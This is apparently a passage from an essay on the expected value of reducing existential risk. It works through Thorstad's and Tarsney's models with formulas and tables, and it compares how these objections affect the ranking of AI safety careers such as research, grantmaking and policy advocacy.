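A cut of a fixed size d is worth d·v/r, so it is less valuable when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth half the value of a century if the risk starts at 2 per cent, but only a twentieth if it starts at 20 per cent. Thorstad argues against the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Many people who hold that view also believe the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100.

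More generous assumptions raise the value of cutting the risk by a tenth, but mostly for optimists. The table gives this value, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Assumption | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The nth century is worth n times as much | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| The nth century is worth n² times as much | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
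| Same value, but the cut applies to every century | 0.56 | 5.6 | 56 |

These values are small only by astronomical standards. In an earlier example, a researcher-year lowered the risk by 1.5 in a million. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century and a century contains 10 billion lives, that reduction is worth 0.0000015 × 10 billion/0.2, or 75,000 lives. GiveWell's charities would save about 60 lives with the $300,000 we assumed a researcher-year costs. Thorstad himself accepts that the benefits to people alive today may make some of this work cost-effective enough to justify. His result is a serious problem mainly for projects that reduce the risk much less, which people defend by pointing to the size of the future.

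### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is r for the next N centuries and then drops to a much lower level s for good, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f·v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period and is never more than f·v. The second is the benefit of reaching the safe period, which can be very large. With r at 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth this many centuries:

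| Later risk per century (s) | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

(A draft of the paper gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but the formula gives 16.)

The reply therefore needs both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad compares the dangerous period to a daily 20 per cent chance of dying. If that lasts for a weekend, you should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but if it lasts for a year, you will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time you have. A higher risk now increases the second term only while r is below 1/N. If the danger lasts for ten centuries, raising the risk above 10 per cent per century makes the cut less valuable.

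Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a drop in risk and finds them inconclusive:

- Humanity may become wiser. But even if countries acted as one, the largest of them would have at most about 20 times as many people to protect as they do now, which is too small a change to explain a drop from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this eventually drives the risk towards zero. But in his model the risk comes from consumption, whereas most of the risk people worry about comes from new technology, and he assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.
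- People may settle other planets. This protects against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI system that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars too.

He leaves out a fourth reason, which matters most for AI safety. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by giving a single authority the power to manage every other risk. If so, making AI safe would do much more than remove one danger. But the authority would have to keep existential risk below about 0.1 per cent per century for hundreds of centuries. It would also have to be good, since a permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe.

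The possibility that risk will fall matters even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that risk stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times what it would be worth if risk were certain to stay constant, and nearly all of the value comes from the case where risk falls.

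Thorstad also criticises the arithmetic behind astronomical estimates. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that people ignore background risk, neglect changes in population, and use cumulative risk where they should use the risk in a given period. *Ethics* published the article in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, estimated that the future could contain at least 10^16 lives, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million. At 10 billion lives per century, such a future lasts a million centuries. We can illustrate each mistake with a constant risk of 1 per cent per century:

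- **Cumulative risk.** Humanity then has a 0.0043 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to only 0.0044 per cent. A cut in this century's risk is therefore much less than an equal cut in the risk of ever dying out.
- **Background risk.** Someone who prevents one catastrophe this century leaves the later ones in place. The expected future is 99 centuries rather than a million, so it contains about 10,000 times fewer lives.
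- **Population.** If each century had half as many people as the one before, all future centuries together would contain only as many people as this one.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Tarsney's model shows how much a case for reducing existential risk can depend on unlikely futures. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a health programme that saves about 333 lives. The other raises the probability that a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now by Δ. The difference lasts until some event makes it irrelevant, either because the civilisation dies out anyway or because another would have taken its place. If such events occur at a rate of λ per year and humanity stays on Earth, the second option is worth about

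Δ × (value of a year of civilisation) ÷ λ

This has the same form as Thorstad's d·v/r. Tarsney sets Δ deliberately low. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for 1,000 years, they would raise its probability by one percentage point. Proportionally, $1 million would raise it by 2 in 100 trillion. With this Δ, the health programme does more good unless λ is below about one in 80 million per year.

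The result changes if humanity starts settling other stars in 1,000 years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so over a wide range of λ, a tenfold fall in λ makes the future about 10,000 times as valuable. Reducing existential risk now does more good if λ is below 0.0135 per cent per year, or about 1.3 per cent per century.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that λ is one in a million per year or less if it does, reducing existential risk is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. But almost all of this value depends on both conditions holding and on the money making the difference, and the probability of all three is about 2 in 100 billion billion. If Tarsney adds a one in a million chance that future people use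 the full energy of stars to run simulated minds, the ratio rises to over 100 billion. One of his reviewers thought it might be right to give such scenarios probabilities as low as 10^−1000.

Many people think it is a mistake for a choice to depend on so small a probability. A person who always maximised expected value would have to give up saving 333 people for almost any chance of a large enough future. Tarsney suggests measuring how far a choice depends on extremes by gradually discarding the best and worst outcomes of each option until the preferred option changes. In his pessimistic case, it changes after he discards around 10^−18 of the probability. With more optimistic inputs, he might have to discard 10^−8 or more.

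Ignoring every small probability isn't a good solution. People sensibly wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is well below one in a million. And if 10,000 researchers each lower a risk by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. If each of them followed a rule of ignoring her own effect, they would all stop. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule that avoids both problems.

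For AI, the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny if the forecasters and alignment researchers mentioned earlier are right to put it at 25 to 30 per cent. One person's effect on that probability is small, as with a single vote in an election. The case for the work also doesn't depend on a vast future. If an AI catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people alive today, lowering its probability by 1.5 in a million saves 12,000 lives in expectation, 200 times as many as giving the $300,000 to GiveWell's charities.

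The worry can return under more sceptical assumptions. If the risk is 1 per cent instead of 10, and each doubling of effort removes 1 per cent of it instead of 10, a researcher-year saves about 116 present lives in expectation, which is still more than 60. If the field also reaches 40,000 researcher-years before the danger arrives, the figure falls to 29. Someone who accepts all these assumptions has to count future generations to justify the work, and if she doubts that the future will be long, she has to rely on unlikely futures too. Survival can't confirm anyone's estimate of the risk, so a high estimate doesn't settle the matter for someone who doesn't share it.

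### Which problems change the choice of job

Some of these problems change the value of every safety job by the same factor, so they don't change how the jobs rank. If Thorstad is right that the future is worth a few centuries rather than millions, a year of grantmaking and a year of research are both worth far less than many people think. Objections to tiny probabilities don't change the ranking either. All the jobs affect the chance of the same catastrophe, so anyone who prefers a higher chance of survival to a lower one can rank them without maximising expected value. Both problems matter a great deal to someone deciding between AI safety and global health.

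Other problems can change the order of the four jobs we compared earlier. The table gives the net researcher-years each job adds per year.

| Change | Non-profit researcher | Company researcher | Grantmaker | Policy advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Survival is worth a thousandth as much | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Laws lower the risk a third as much as expected | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
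| Safety work has a 40% chance of backfiring | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| The advocate's law works for three centuries | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

**Missing feedback.** The third row shows what can happen when people judge jobs by different intermediate measures. An advocate can count laws and a researcher can count solved problems, but nobody can observe how much either lowers the risk. A threefold error in estimating one of these effects is enough to turn the advocate's contribution negative.

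**Unknown sign.** In the fourth row, safety work that backfires does as much damage as it would otherwise have done good, in addition to the harms already counted. Jobs with more potential to do good therefore also carry more risk. The non-profit research job ranks above the grantmaking job once the chance of backfiring exceeds about 37 per cent. Under the maximality rule, someone who considers every chance from 20 to 50 per cent reasonable would have no preference between the two.

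That rule can still rank jobs that share the same uncertain side effects. If two jobs speed up AI by the same unknown amount, and the first also does 3 units of good while the second does 1, the first is better by 2 units however good or bad the speed-up is. An applicant may therefore be able to choose between two similar research posts even if she can't tell whether either is better than staying out of the field.

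**How long the effects last.** In the last row, the risk is 20 per cent in every century, and the law cuts it by the same fraction for three centuries instead of one. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the second century and a 64 per cent chance of reaching the third, so the law's benefit is 2.44 times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) what it would be if the law lasted one century, and the advocate ranks first. If the danger ends after this century, the law's later effects add almost nothing and the grantmaker stays ahead. Tarsney suspects that people can undo reforms of institutions and values relatively easily, or achieve them later anyway, which would favour work that prevents extinction directly. An advocate who relies on lasting effects should check how long similar laws have survived and whether someone else would soon have passed hers.
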